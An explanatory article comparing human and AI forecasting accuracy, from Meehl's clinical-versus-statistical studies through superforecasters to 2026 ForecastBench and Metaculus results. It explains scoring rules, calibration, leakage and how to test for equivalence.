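# AI and human judgement in analytic and strategic decisions: accuracy, oversight and delegation

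## What is compared, and how the question arose

Governments, companies and courts rely on judgements that nobody can reach by calculation alone, such as how likely a war is, what a pile of documents shows, or whether a firm should enter a new market. Until recently people made nearly all of these judgements, although researchers have tested people against simple formulas since the 1920s. Researchers now also compare people with language models, which are programs that learn from very large bodies of text and can read and write prose, because these models can supply a probability, a report or a recommendation on request. The debate about them is partly about whether they judge more accurately than people and partly about authority, because predicting better than an executive does not give a system the executive's power to decide.

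### Forecasts, analyses and decisions

A forecast is a probability for an event whose outcome is still open. One example, from an early-2010s tournament described in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, is the probability that a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person during 2013. An analysis is a conclusion about the current situation, drawn from evidence, as when an intelligence officer studies satellite photographs of a reactor and concludes that a country is producing material for bombs. A strategic decision is a choice among long-term courses of action. For example, a carmaker might decide whether to build its own battery plant or sign a ten-year contract with a supplier.

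The forecast can be checked once the outcome is known. The analysis may never be checked if the reactor stays closed to inspectors. The strategic decision can be only partly checked, because the carmaker sees how its chosen course turned out but not how the other would have.

Every decision involves predictions. Clinicians used to object to statistical forecasts by saying that they wanted to change a patient's behaviour, not just predict it. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996), the psychologists Grove and Meehl replied that clinicians choose a treatment only because they expect it to improve the chance of a good outcome, and that doing nothing is also an option with its own chance of a good outcome.

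A prediction does not settle what to decide or who has the power to decide. Suppose a table puts a prisoner's chance of reoffending after release at 15%. If a parole board thinks that releasing a person who reoffends is four times as bad as holding a person who would not have, it should release whenever p, the chance of reoffending, is below 20%, because 4p is then smaller than 1 − p. A board that thinks the first mistake is nine times as bad should release only below 10%. The first board should therefore release this prisoner and the second should not, though both accept the 15% and neither has made an error of prediction. The law gives the power to decide to the board, not to the table's designer.

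### Clinicians and formulas

The earliest test that Grove and Meehl knew of also concerned parole. In 1928 the Illinois State Board of Parole published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. He took 21 facts about each offender, such as the crime, the sentence and the number of earlier offences, and counted those that experts considered favourable or unfavourable, giving each fact equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted outcomes. They were slightly more accurate than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure. They also left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every case.

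Later studies gave the human judges more information. In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation at predicting students' first-year grades. The equation used an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors had both of these plus personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

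The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction clinical if a person weighed the facts in their head, perhaps after talking with colleagues, and statistical if a fixed rule combined them, so that the same facts always produced the same answer. Statistical prediction equalled or beat clinical prediction in every study, if one accepts a later correction to one study that Meehl had originally scored in the clinicians' favour.

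Meehl distinguished the kind of information from the way of combining it, a distinction missed by people who take the result as a verdict on human perception. A formula can use a nurse's impression or a psychiatrist's rating as an input. In 1941 Wittman did this with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatric impressions, some highly interpretive, and Wittman set the weights by judgement. The scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 52% and 49% respectively. Kuncel and colleagues (2013) concluded from several reviews that people collect information effectively but are less good at combining it into a final judgement.

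*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest test of Meehl's conclusion, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was on average about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. It substantially outperformed them in fewer than half of the studies (33% to 47%, depending on the analysis), so "equal or better" is a fairer summary than "better".

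The design of the pooled comparison makes the result harder to dismiss. Grove and Meehl report that it excluded studies in which the two methods judged different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula could not. In most of the studies the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. Clinicians' professional training and experience made little difference to how well they did against the formula. The authors had hoped to find areas in which clinicians excel but found none, and the few studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious feature in common.

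Still, nearly all of this evidence concerns situations with many similar cases and known outcomes. A parole board can learn from thousands of earlier parolees, but a government deciding whether to go to war has no comparable set of past cases.

### Noise

Why should a crude count of 21 facts hold its own against a trained psychiatrist? Much of the answer is that the count gives the same output every time it receives the same input, and the psychiatrist does not. Psychologists call this random variation in judgement noise. Suppose that a judge's estimate for a case equals the judge's own average for cases of that kind plus a random error that averages out to zero. The expected squared error of the estimate is then

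(average − truth)² + variance of the random error.

The left-hand term is bias, a consistent error in one direction. The right-hand term is noise, which is zero for a formula. If a judge's probabilities scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, noise adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the squared error. A formula with exactly the judge's biases would therefore have a squared error 0.01 lower.

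Researchers have in effect run this test. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier work suggesting that statistical models outperform human forecasters even when the models merely mimic the forecasters' own strategies. Grove and Meehl cite results in which equations with equal or even randomly scrambled weights do remarkably well. Accuracy depends on more than consistency, though. In the pooled studies, equations with properly fitted weights did better than plain sums, and a consistent but badly biased rule will be wrong in the same way every time.

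People can also reduce noise by averaging their estimates. If four judges have the same information and make independent random errors, the average of their estimates has a quarter of the noise variance of a single estimate, or 0.0025 in the example above. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that when forecasters disagree because they know different things, a simple average does not make full use of what each knows, and more elaborate methods of combination should do better.

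The best-known objection to formulas is a case that Meehl himself invented. An equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone who knows this should overrule the equation. Grove and Meehl argue that clinicians still should not overrule formulas whenever they notice something special about a case. When clinician and formula agree, they are right equally often, so if clinicians were usually right when the two disagree, they would beat the formula overall. The studies show that they do not, so clinicians tend to be wrong when they depart from the formula.

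Grove and Meehl concede that this argument is less precise than it looks. In some disagreements, the clinician has spotted a real "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. In others, the clinician has simply weighed the usual facts inconsistently, and there could be enough of these cases to hide a good record on the real exceptions. Grove and Meehl advised overruling the formula only when the exception is very clear. They knew of no study that had tested the point, which matters wherever a person can overrule a machine.

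### Political experts and superforecasters

World politics offers fewer repeated cases, and for a long time nobody tracked how accurate experts' predictions about it were. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did so for almost 20 years, gathering about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that a typical question offered three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each one was.

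The experts were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Those Tetlock called foxes did better than those he called hedgehogs, who had a greater need for a firm, final answer.

Reviewers turned this into the claim that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Tetlock has since rejected that reading. In their 2023 article, he and his colleagues write that specialists struggled to outperform experts from other fields, and to beat a simple extrapolation of past rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. That is a poor result, but the comparison is with a decent rule, not with chance. The study is also weak evidence of how well people can forecast when they try their hardest, because Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity and there were no public winners or losers. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds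 forecasting models, argued in *Judging Judgment* (2010) that certain models had beaten both expert judgement and rival models in hundreds of published real-time forecasts.

Some of Tetlock's questions looked much further ahead, up to 25 years, and he could score them only in 2022. In 1988 and 1997 he asked forecasters which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked which borders would change over the same periods. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. This is weak evidence because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time, but it does count against the view that nobody can forecast that far ahead.

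People also often miscalculate risk over long horizons. If an event has probability f each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. A risk of 1% a year therefore becomes 63.4% over a century. Forecasters who mistakenly average the yearly figures will answer 1%, and those who add them will answer 100%. Strategic decisions often depend on such cumulative risks.

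IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament among five university-based teams from 2011 to 2015 to find out how good human forecasting could become. It involved more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions, according to Schoemaker and Tetlock's *Superforecasting* (2016). The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers had launched, won. The project reported in 2014 that its best method beat the simple average of a control group by 60% and the other teams by 40% on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between probabilities and outcomes.

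Each year the project chose its superforecasters by record alone, placing the top 2% of its forecasters in elite teams. In the second year there were five teams of 12. Some experts whom the project consulted expected the superforecasters' accuracy to fall back towards the average, as it would if they had only been lucky, but Mellers and her colleagues reported in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that it stayed high for two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it does not isolate the effect of talent, since the superforecasters also had able teammates and a flattering title. In 2014 Tetlock and colleagues were still planning experiments to separate these influences.

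Even the strongest human performance on record came partly from a formula that combined people's judgements. The project attributed gains of roughly 10% each to recruiting better forecasters, training them and having them work in teams or prediction markets. It attributed a further 35% to the algorithm that combined their forecasts. One step in the algorithm pushed the combined probability, p, away from 50% by adjusting its log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Doubling the log-odds, for instance, turns a forecast of 70% into one of about 84%.

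### From formulas to language models

All of these formulas needed someone to decide which facts counted and to turn them into codes or numbers, whereas a language model can read text such as news reports, court filings or interview notes directly. It also needs no dataset of past cases built for the question, so people can ask it one-off political and strategic questions that no parole table could cover. Unlike a formula, however, it may answer the same question differently on different runs.

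Anyone deciding whether to assign a class of judgements to people, AI systems or both has to measure accuracy first, because otherwise nobody knows what either would contribute. They can then choose a sensible arrangement, and the best one may not give the whole job to the more accurate side. The arrangement determines who sees a case before the decision takes effect and who could have stopped it. Once an organisation knows this, it can settle who is accountable for the result.

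## Setting up a fair comparison

To compare its analysts with an AI system, an organisation has to choose which questions to ask and how many, how to score the answers, which people will represent human performance, and what each side may read and for how long. Any of these choices can change which side does better, so the organisation should make them all before it sees any outcomes.

### The questions

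The test questions should resemble those the organisation might later hand over to AI, because accuracy varies a lot by subject. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 yes/no questions from the betting site Polymarket, without letting them search for news. On the more recent questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. By comparison, the overall scores of the four Claude models tested differed by at most 0.009.

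A fair comparison also depends on the mix of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares language models with superforecasters and the public. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that half of its questions come from data series, such as whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen in a year's time. The other half come from prediction platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date. The overall score is the simple average of the scores on the two halves. In Dominus (2026), *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum analyst counts 57 platform questions and 521 data questions among those that the superforecasters had answered and that had resolved by August 2026, so each platform question counted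 as much as about nine data questions. An organisation that cares mainly about one-off political events should look at the platform score alone.

Even that half is mixed. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that anyone with a sports database could work on one of the platform questions, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but readers can check its point against the list of questions. It adds in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the questions resolved so far lean towards short horizons. A good score on them is therefore weak evidence about five-year forecasts. Strategic decisions are harder still to assess because nobody sees the outcomes of the options not chosen.

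AI systems and people should answer the same questions under the same rule for skipped questions, as Grove and Meehl required. According to Dominus, ForecastBench's organisers enter 50% for any missing forecast, so that a system gains nothing by skipping a question when it has relevant information.

### The score

The usual score for yes/no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

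Here f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of questions. Suppose two forecasters answer three questions, and the outcomes are yes, yes and no.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.14 / 3 = 0.047 |
| Ben | 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.19 / 3 = 0.063 |

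Lower is better, so Ana wins, although Ben did better on the third question.

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, which is easy to beat when most answers are no. If 30% of the events happen, someone who says 30% every time scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. On the recent questions in Li and colleagues' test, a constant forecast scored about 0.216. The Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5 7B, did worse than the constant, at 0.234. Every comparison should include a constant forecast, because without one it can show that two sides are equally accurate but not whether both are nearly useless.

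The Brier score also rewards honesty. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states f, the expected squared error is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the left-hand term, which is smallest when f equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The average absolute error, |f − o|, is not proper. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect an absolute error of 0.42 if they forecast 70%, but only 0.30 if they forecast 100%.

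Few people have a feel for squared probabilities, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a conversion that ForecastBench now uses:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Perfect foresight gives an index of 100%, and forecasting 50% every time gives 50%. Ana's index is 78.4% and Ben's is 74.8%. The index is not the share of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for everything that happens and 49% for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of only 51%.

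Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was proper, but withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers pointed out the error. On a single question, the index reduces to absolute error, which rewards forecasters for exaggerating their confidence. With ten independent questions, the best strategy is already close to reporting honest probabilities, and ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions. ForecastBench also averages scores before converting them, so the index gives the same ranking as the Brier score.

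#### Adjusting for difficulty

The term p(1 − p) also makes it unfair to compare raw Brier scores from different sets of questions. A forecaster who knows every true probability would still expect to score 0.25 on coin tosses but 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. ForecastBench has this problem because its forecasters joined at different times and answered different questions.

Bastani and colleagues adjust each score for the question's difficulty. For platform questions, they measure difficulty by the squared error of the market's price. For data questions, they use a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each squared error as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and chance, and estimates all the effects together. Suppose system A scores 0.10 on questions where the market scores 0.06, and system B scores 0.14 on questions where the market scores 0.12. Lower scores are better,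 so A has the better raw score. But A is 0.04 worse than the market and B is only 0.02 worse, so the adjustment favours B.

The adjusted scores then need a constant to bring them back to the familiar scale. This constant changes as more questions resolve, so index figures are comparable only if they are from the same day. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published index on platform questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and their adjusted score had not changed.

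#### The head-to-head score

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares two sides directly. On a yes/no question its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(probability side A gave to the actual outcome / probability side B gave to it).

Zero means A and B were equally accurate. An average of −20 means that A's probability for the actual outcome was typically e^(−0.2), or about 82%, of B's, for example 57% when B's was 70%.

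This score is based on the logarithmic score, which is also proper but penalises confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9%. In head-to-head points, the move gains 0.9 if the event happens and loses 230 if it does not. In the second case, the move adds only about 0.018 to the squared error. Metaculus limits such losses by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions. The logarithmic score suits an organisation for which one confident miss would be a disaster.

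Two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model, each rewarded with a different score. The copy trained on the Brier score had the better Brier score (0.1648 against 0.1653), and the copy trained on the logarithmic score had the better logarithmic score (−0.513 against −0.519). These gaps are tiny, but a tester who chose the score after seeing the results could have declared either copy the winner.

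### Calibration, discrimination and rank

A single score does not show why one side did better. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten probability bands. For each band, they find the gap between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. If a band has 40 forecasts averaging 70%, and 24 of the events (60%) happen, its gap is 10 percentage points.

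Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. A common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Ana and Ben both have an AUC of 1, because each gave the lowest probability to the event that did not happen. Ana's better Brier score therefore comes entirely from the sizes of her probabilities.

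A forecaster can be well calibrated and still know very little. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, tested four AI agents, meaning language models that run their own searches before they answer. They split each Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Refinement measures discrimination, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. The agent built on Grok 4.20 had the lowest calibration error of the four, 0.003, but also the lowest refinement, 0.039, and the worst Brier score, 0.165. Liptay and colleagues liken it to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day and never looks at a radar. The agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly higher calibration error, 0.005, but a refinement of 0.073 and a Brier score of 0.131.

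Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on the decision. A parole board that releases prisoners whose estimated risk of reoffending is below a fixed threshold needs calibration, because underestimating a 25% risk as 15% could lead it to release the wrong people. An inspectorate that can visit only 20 of 200 factories needs discrimination, because it only has to know which 20 are the most dangerous.

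Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. With n items and no ties, Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If a test ranks four forecasters correctly except that it swaps the top two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Dominus reports that the Forecasting Research Institute used this measure to check its difficulty adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ability it knew. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with true ability, against 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Rank correlation does not measure the size of the gaps between items, so a system could order a list of risks perfectly and still overstate every one.

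### The human baseline

A comparison should test the system against the people it might replace or assist. A ministry that wants to know whether a system would do better than its own analysts has to test those analysts. Finding that the system outperforms the public is of little use to the ministry, and finding that superforecasters outperform the system matters only if the ministry could hire some.

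Comparing a team with an individual is a common mistake, because averaging forecasts helps machines as well as people. Liptay and colleagues found that the average of four agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.125, while the best single agent scored 0.130. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, includes a description by the developer xAI of a ForecastBench entry that averaged eight forecasts from one model. In a tournament in early 2026, Metaculus compared the combined forecasts of ten bots (its word for automated forecasting systems) with those of ten of its Pro forecasters and found that the two teams performed about equally well. When it ranked everyone individually, Pros took nine of the top ten places. Both results are correct, but an organisation that plans to use a single system should not rely on the team result.

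Working conditions also affect how well people forecast. Good Judgment complains that the superforecasters on ForecastBench had to answer many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. It says about eight of them answered each question, while even its most basic commercial job uses at least 16, who can discuss and revise their forecasts. The complaint is plausible, since teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, but nobody has measured how much better the superforecasters would have done on these questions under Good Judgment's usual conditions.

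ForecastBench's human baseline is also old. Its 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and Bastani and colleagues note that the latest models have answered none of the same questions. The two groups can only be compared through other models that share questions with each, and every step adds error. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026 by the benchmark's organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, acknowledges that this extrapolation grows less reliable over time and announces a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Human performance may also have changed since the 2024 round, partly because many people can now consult language models.

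### Information and time

In the Metaculus tournament, the Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that period, though this meant they could use more recent news.

What counts as fair depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who wants to know whether the AI or the person judges better should give both the same file and the same deadline. If the purpose is to decide which arrangement to buy, the tester should let each work as it would in practice and record the cost. The agents that Liptay and colleagues tested typically took five or six minutes per question and cost between $0.14 and $0.55. If a person needs three days to do slightly better, organisations will differ on whether the improvement is worth the wait.

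Whether models do their own research or receive the same evidence can change which one ranks higher. When the agents did their own research, Claude Opus 4.6 beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, scoring 0.131 to Gemini's 0.143 (lower is better). When Liptay and colleagues gave both models the same research summaries and no search access, Gemini won with 0.141 to Opus's 0.153. Opus was apparently better at finding evidence, and Gemini at weighing the evidence it was given. Meehl drew much the same distinction between collecting facts and combining them.

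### Leakage

Waiting for outcomes is slow, so many researchers use back-tests, in which a system "forecasts" events that have already happened. Back-tests risk leakage, because the model may have learned the outcome in training, or its searches may turn up a page written or edited after the event. Human forecasters could also remember what happened.

A little leakage can look like real progress. Suppose a system's true Brier score is 0.15, but the answers to 5% of the questions have leaked and it scores a perfect zero on those. Its measured score improves by 0.0075, to 0.1425. That is close to the 0.009 gain Liptay and colleagues measured when they replaced Gemini 3.0 Pro with 3.1 Pro.

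Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues cite research in which models told to "forget" later events still did not behave as if they were ignorant of them. It is better to use only questions that resolved after the model's training data ends, but the dates are easy to get wrong. Li and colleagues treated questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards as safe for all of their models. However, they list later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, the latest in January 2026, so those models' training data may have included some of the outcomes.

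Average scores may not reveal the problem either. All four Claude models did slightly worse on the older questions, although simple recall would have helped them there. But on the newer questions they did worse on heavily traded events than on obscure ones, while on the older questions they did at least as well on the heavily traded events. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models remembered some famous outcomes.

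To stop leakage through searches, Liptay and colleagues saved about 10,100 web pages for each of their questions in October 2025 and let the agents search only those. A model can still use what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026, appeared to use knowledge from after the questions were written. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, does not treat several papers claiming that language models beat superforecasters as conclusive, because they depend on back-tests and many of them report leakage.

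Back-tests are still useful for development. FutureSearch, where Liptay and colleagues work, does most of its development on resolved questions but treats live tournaments as the definitive test, according to its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). In a prospective test, the outcome cannot leak as long as it is still unknown when the forecasts are submitted.

### Picking the winner afterwards

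If enough systems enter a test, some will do well by luck. When 100 systems are equally accurate and their measurement errors are independent, the top scorer will on average appear about 2.5 standard errors better than it is. Systems that answer the same questions tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

Metaculus avoids this by using separate questions to choose its bot team. In the early 2026 tournament, it ranked the bots on questions the Pros never saw, then compared the top ten with the Pros on 99 other questions. A developer who repeatedly tunes a system on the same resolved questions has a similar problem and needs fresh questions for the final test.

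A tester who compares many systems on the same questions should require stronger evidence that any one of them is better. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. If all of them had been only as good as the price, about 13 would still have seemed significantly better in an ordinary test at the 5% level. After a standard correction for the number of tests, none of the entries was significantly better than the price.

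Stopping a comparison early can also produce a lucky winner, so the tester should fix the end date in advance. Good Judgment points out that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ForecastBench table in March 2026, but that three of them had fallen behind by April as more questions resolved.

### How many questions

In the Metaculus tournament, the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, about twice the standard error, so the standard error is about 1.82. Multiplying that by √99 gives the standard deviation of the scores across questions, about 18 points.

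The number of questions needed to detect a true gap d when the spread is s is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For a gap of 1.25 points, n = 7.84 × 18² / 1.25², or about 1,600 questions. That is 16 tournaments of the same size. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many questions, because the gap is squared.

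The spread, s, depends on which two sides are compared. If they tend to be wrong on the same questions, most of the luck cancels out in the gap between their scores. In Liptay and colleagues' test, the interval for the gap between Opus and Gemini was about twice as wide as the interval for the gap between the team's best system and the average of four agents, although the numbers of questions were nearly the same. An organisation can estimate s for its own comparison with a small pilot.

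Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Ten questions about the same election, for example, may provide little more information than one. If questions come in groups of m, and the scores within a group have a correlation of r, then n questions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. A hundred questions in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5 therefore provide about as much information as 33 independent questions.

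### Showing that two sides are equal

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The p-value for the top system, from Cassi AI, was 0.41. This means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The Institute correctly concludes that it cannot reject equal accuracy. But a high p-value can mean either that the two are equally accurate or that the test was too small to tell them apart, as a test of ten questions would be for almost any two competent forecasters.

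An equivalence test requires positive evidence that the gap is small. The tester chooses a margin, the largest gap that would make no practical difference, and checks whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the tester runs a separate test at the 5% level in each direction.

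The 90% interval for the difference between the bots and Pros runs from about −4.3 to 1.8 points. The teams therefore count as equivalent if the margin is 5 points, but not if it is 3. A 5-point margin means that one side gives the actual outcome about 95% of the probability the other gives it, and a 3-point margin means about 97%. A tester who set the margin after seeing these figures could choose which result to report. If the two teams were equally accurate, a tournament would need about 310 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 3 points.

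The margin should depend on the decision. An organisation might accept slightly worse forecasts to get them in minutes. It then needs to rule out only that the system is worse than its people by more than the margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. With a 3-point margin, the bots fail this test too, because the data are still consistent with a deficit of 4.3 points.

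## Forecasting world events

On questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast world events about as accurately as very good human forecasters. Most of the evidence comes from two live tests, ForecastBench and the matches that Metaculus runs between bots and its Pro forecasters. The top entries in both are systems in which software directs one or more language models to research a question, forecast several times and combine the results.

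### How a forecasting system works

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several agents first work separately on the same question. Each agent writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to choose its next query. After finishing its research, it writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.

In older systems, a model wrote a handful of search queries in advance, and the software gave it the results. On ForecastBench questions, a model with no search had a Brier score of 0.123 (lower is better). Searches fixed in advance, using the better of two search services, lowered the score to 0.117, and letting the agent choose its searches as it went lowered it to 0.114.

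The agents' forecasts for a question can differ widely, since one agent may have missed an important article and another may have started from the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind usually happen). A simple average of the forecasts is hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the forecasts and decide on a final figure, it did substantially worse than the average because it gave outliers too much weight. They did better by giving a "supervisor" agent the narrower job of finding where the agents disagree and running new searches to settle the point. For example, if one agent assumes that a parliament has never rejected a budget and another assumes that it has done so twice, the supervisor can look up the record instead of averaging their forecasts.

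Finally, the software corrects for excessive caution. Language models tend to hedge towards 50%, so an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of only 60%. The correction, called Platt scaling, is

log-odds of final forecast = a × log-odds of original forecast + b.

Developers choose a and b by fitting them to questions with known outcomes. If a is 1.5 and b is 0, a forecast of 80% becomes 89% and one of 20% becomes 11%. The Good Judgment Project adjusted its human forecasts in much the same way.

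Other systems arrange the steps differently. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the one built by Cassi, a British startup, first breaks the question into sub-questions. If the question is whether OpenAI will file for a stock market listing by March, these might include whether it has hired banks and how long other companies took to file after doing so. The system searches for information on each sub-question, discards irrelevant or outdated results, and has several models forecast. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

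Metaculus runs much simpler bots of its own for comparison. They search the news, run the same prompt of about 30 lines five times and combine the answers. In the prompt, Metaculus asks the model for the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes, and notes that the world usually changes slowly. The best of these bots came 2nd out of 96 in the bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025, 14th out of 134 that autumn and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, so more elaborate software now seems to give an advantage. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, which covered 39 developers in the autumn 2025 tournament, reached the same conclusion.

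The underlying model still matters. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots, with the two bots in each pair differing only in how much the model reasoned before answering. The bot that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs. If reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256, but the pairs were not fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

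The systems of 2024 were much weaker. In ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.133, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters and 0.145 for members of the public. Two studies from 2024 found no evidence that access to search made models more accurate. Alur and colleagues attribute this to the fixed searches used then and to the inclusion of market prices in the prompt, since a price already reflects much of the news.

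### ForecastBench

Each ForecastBench round has 250 data questions and 250 platform questions. Software generates the data questions from templates, using sources such as a database of armed conflicts, share prices and official economic statistics. The platform questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The human benchmark is the median of the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts for each question.

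Alur and colleagues had already claimed in 2025 that their AI system matched superforecasters. On 498 questions from the 2024 round, the system had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters had 0.111. But the developers ran this back-test themselves, and they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained information from after the forecasting date.

On the live leaderboard, people stayed ahead for longer. In April 2026 the superforecasters led on platform questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index (higher is better). AI systems drew level on data questions in May, and on 29 June one of them moved ahead on platform questions for the first time. In July the Institute announced that Cassi's system, two entries from xAI and one from Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The xAI and DeepMind entries had one-sided p-values of 0.16, 0.15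 and 0.14, compared with 0.41 for Cassi's system, so a real difference from the superforecasters is harder to rule out for those three.

The Institute gives more weight to the platform questions. Looking up figures and working out base rates helps with data questions, and language models do both quickly, whereas platform questions often concern one-off events. However, Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on platform questions is small. By Dominus's calculation, Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 better than the market price's, with a 95% interval from 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters' score was 0.017 better, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.035. The intervals mostly overlap, and the Institute says its results fit parity better than an AI victory.

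### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment replied later in July that the human forecasts were two years old, a weakness the Institute had acknowledged. Their age does not necessarily favour the AI models, because ForecastBench scores platform forecasts against the market price of the same date. It could still matter if the 2024 questions were unusually easy or hard for people. Dominus tested one version of this possibility by adjusting for how uncertain the market was about each question, and the superforecasters' margin over the market hardly changed, from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

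The adjustment cannot show whether superforecasters have improved since 2024. The Institute does not appear to have published results from its planned autumn round by the start of December.

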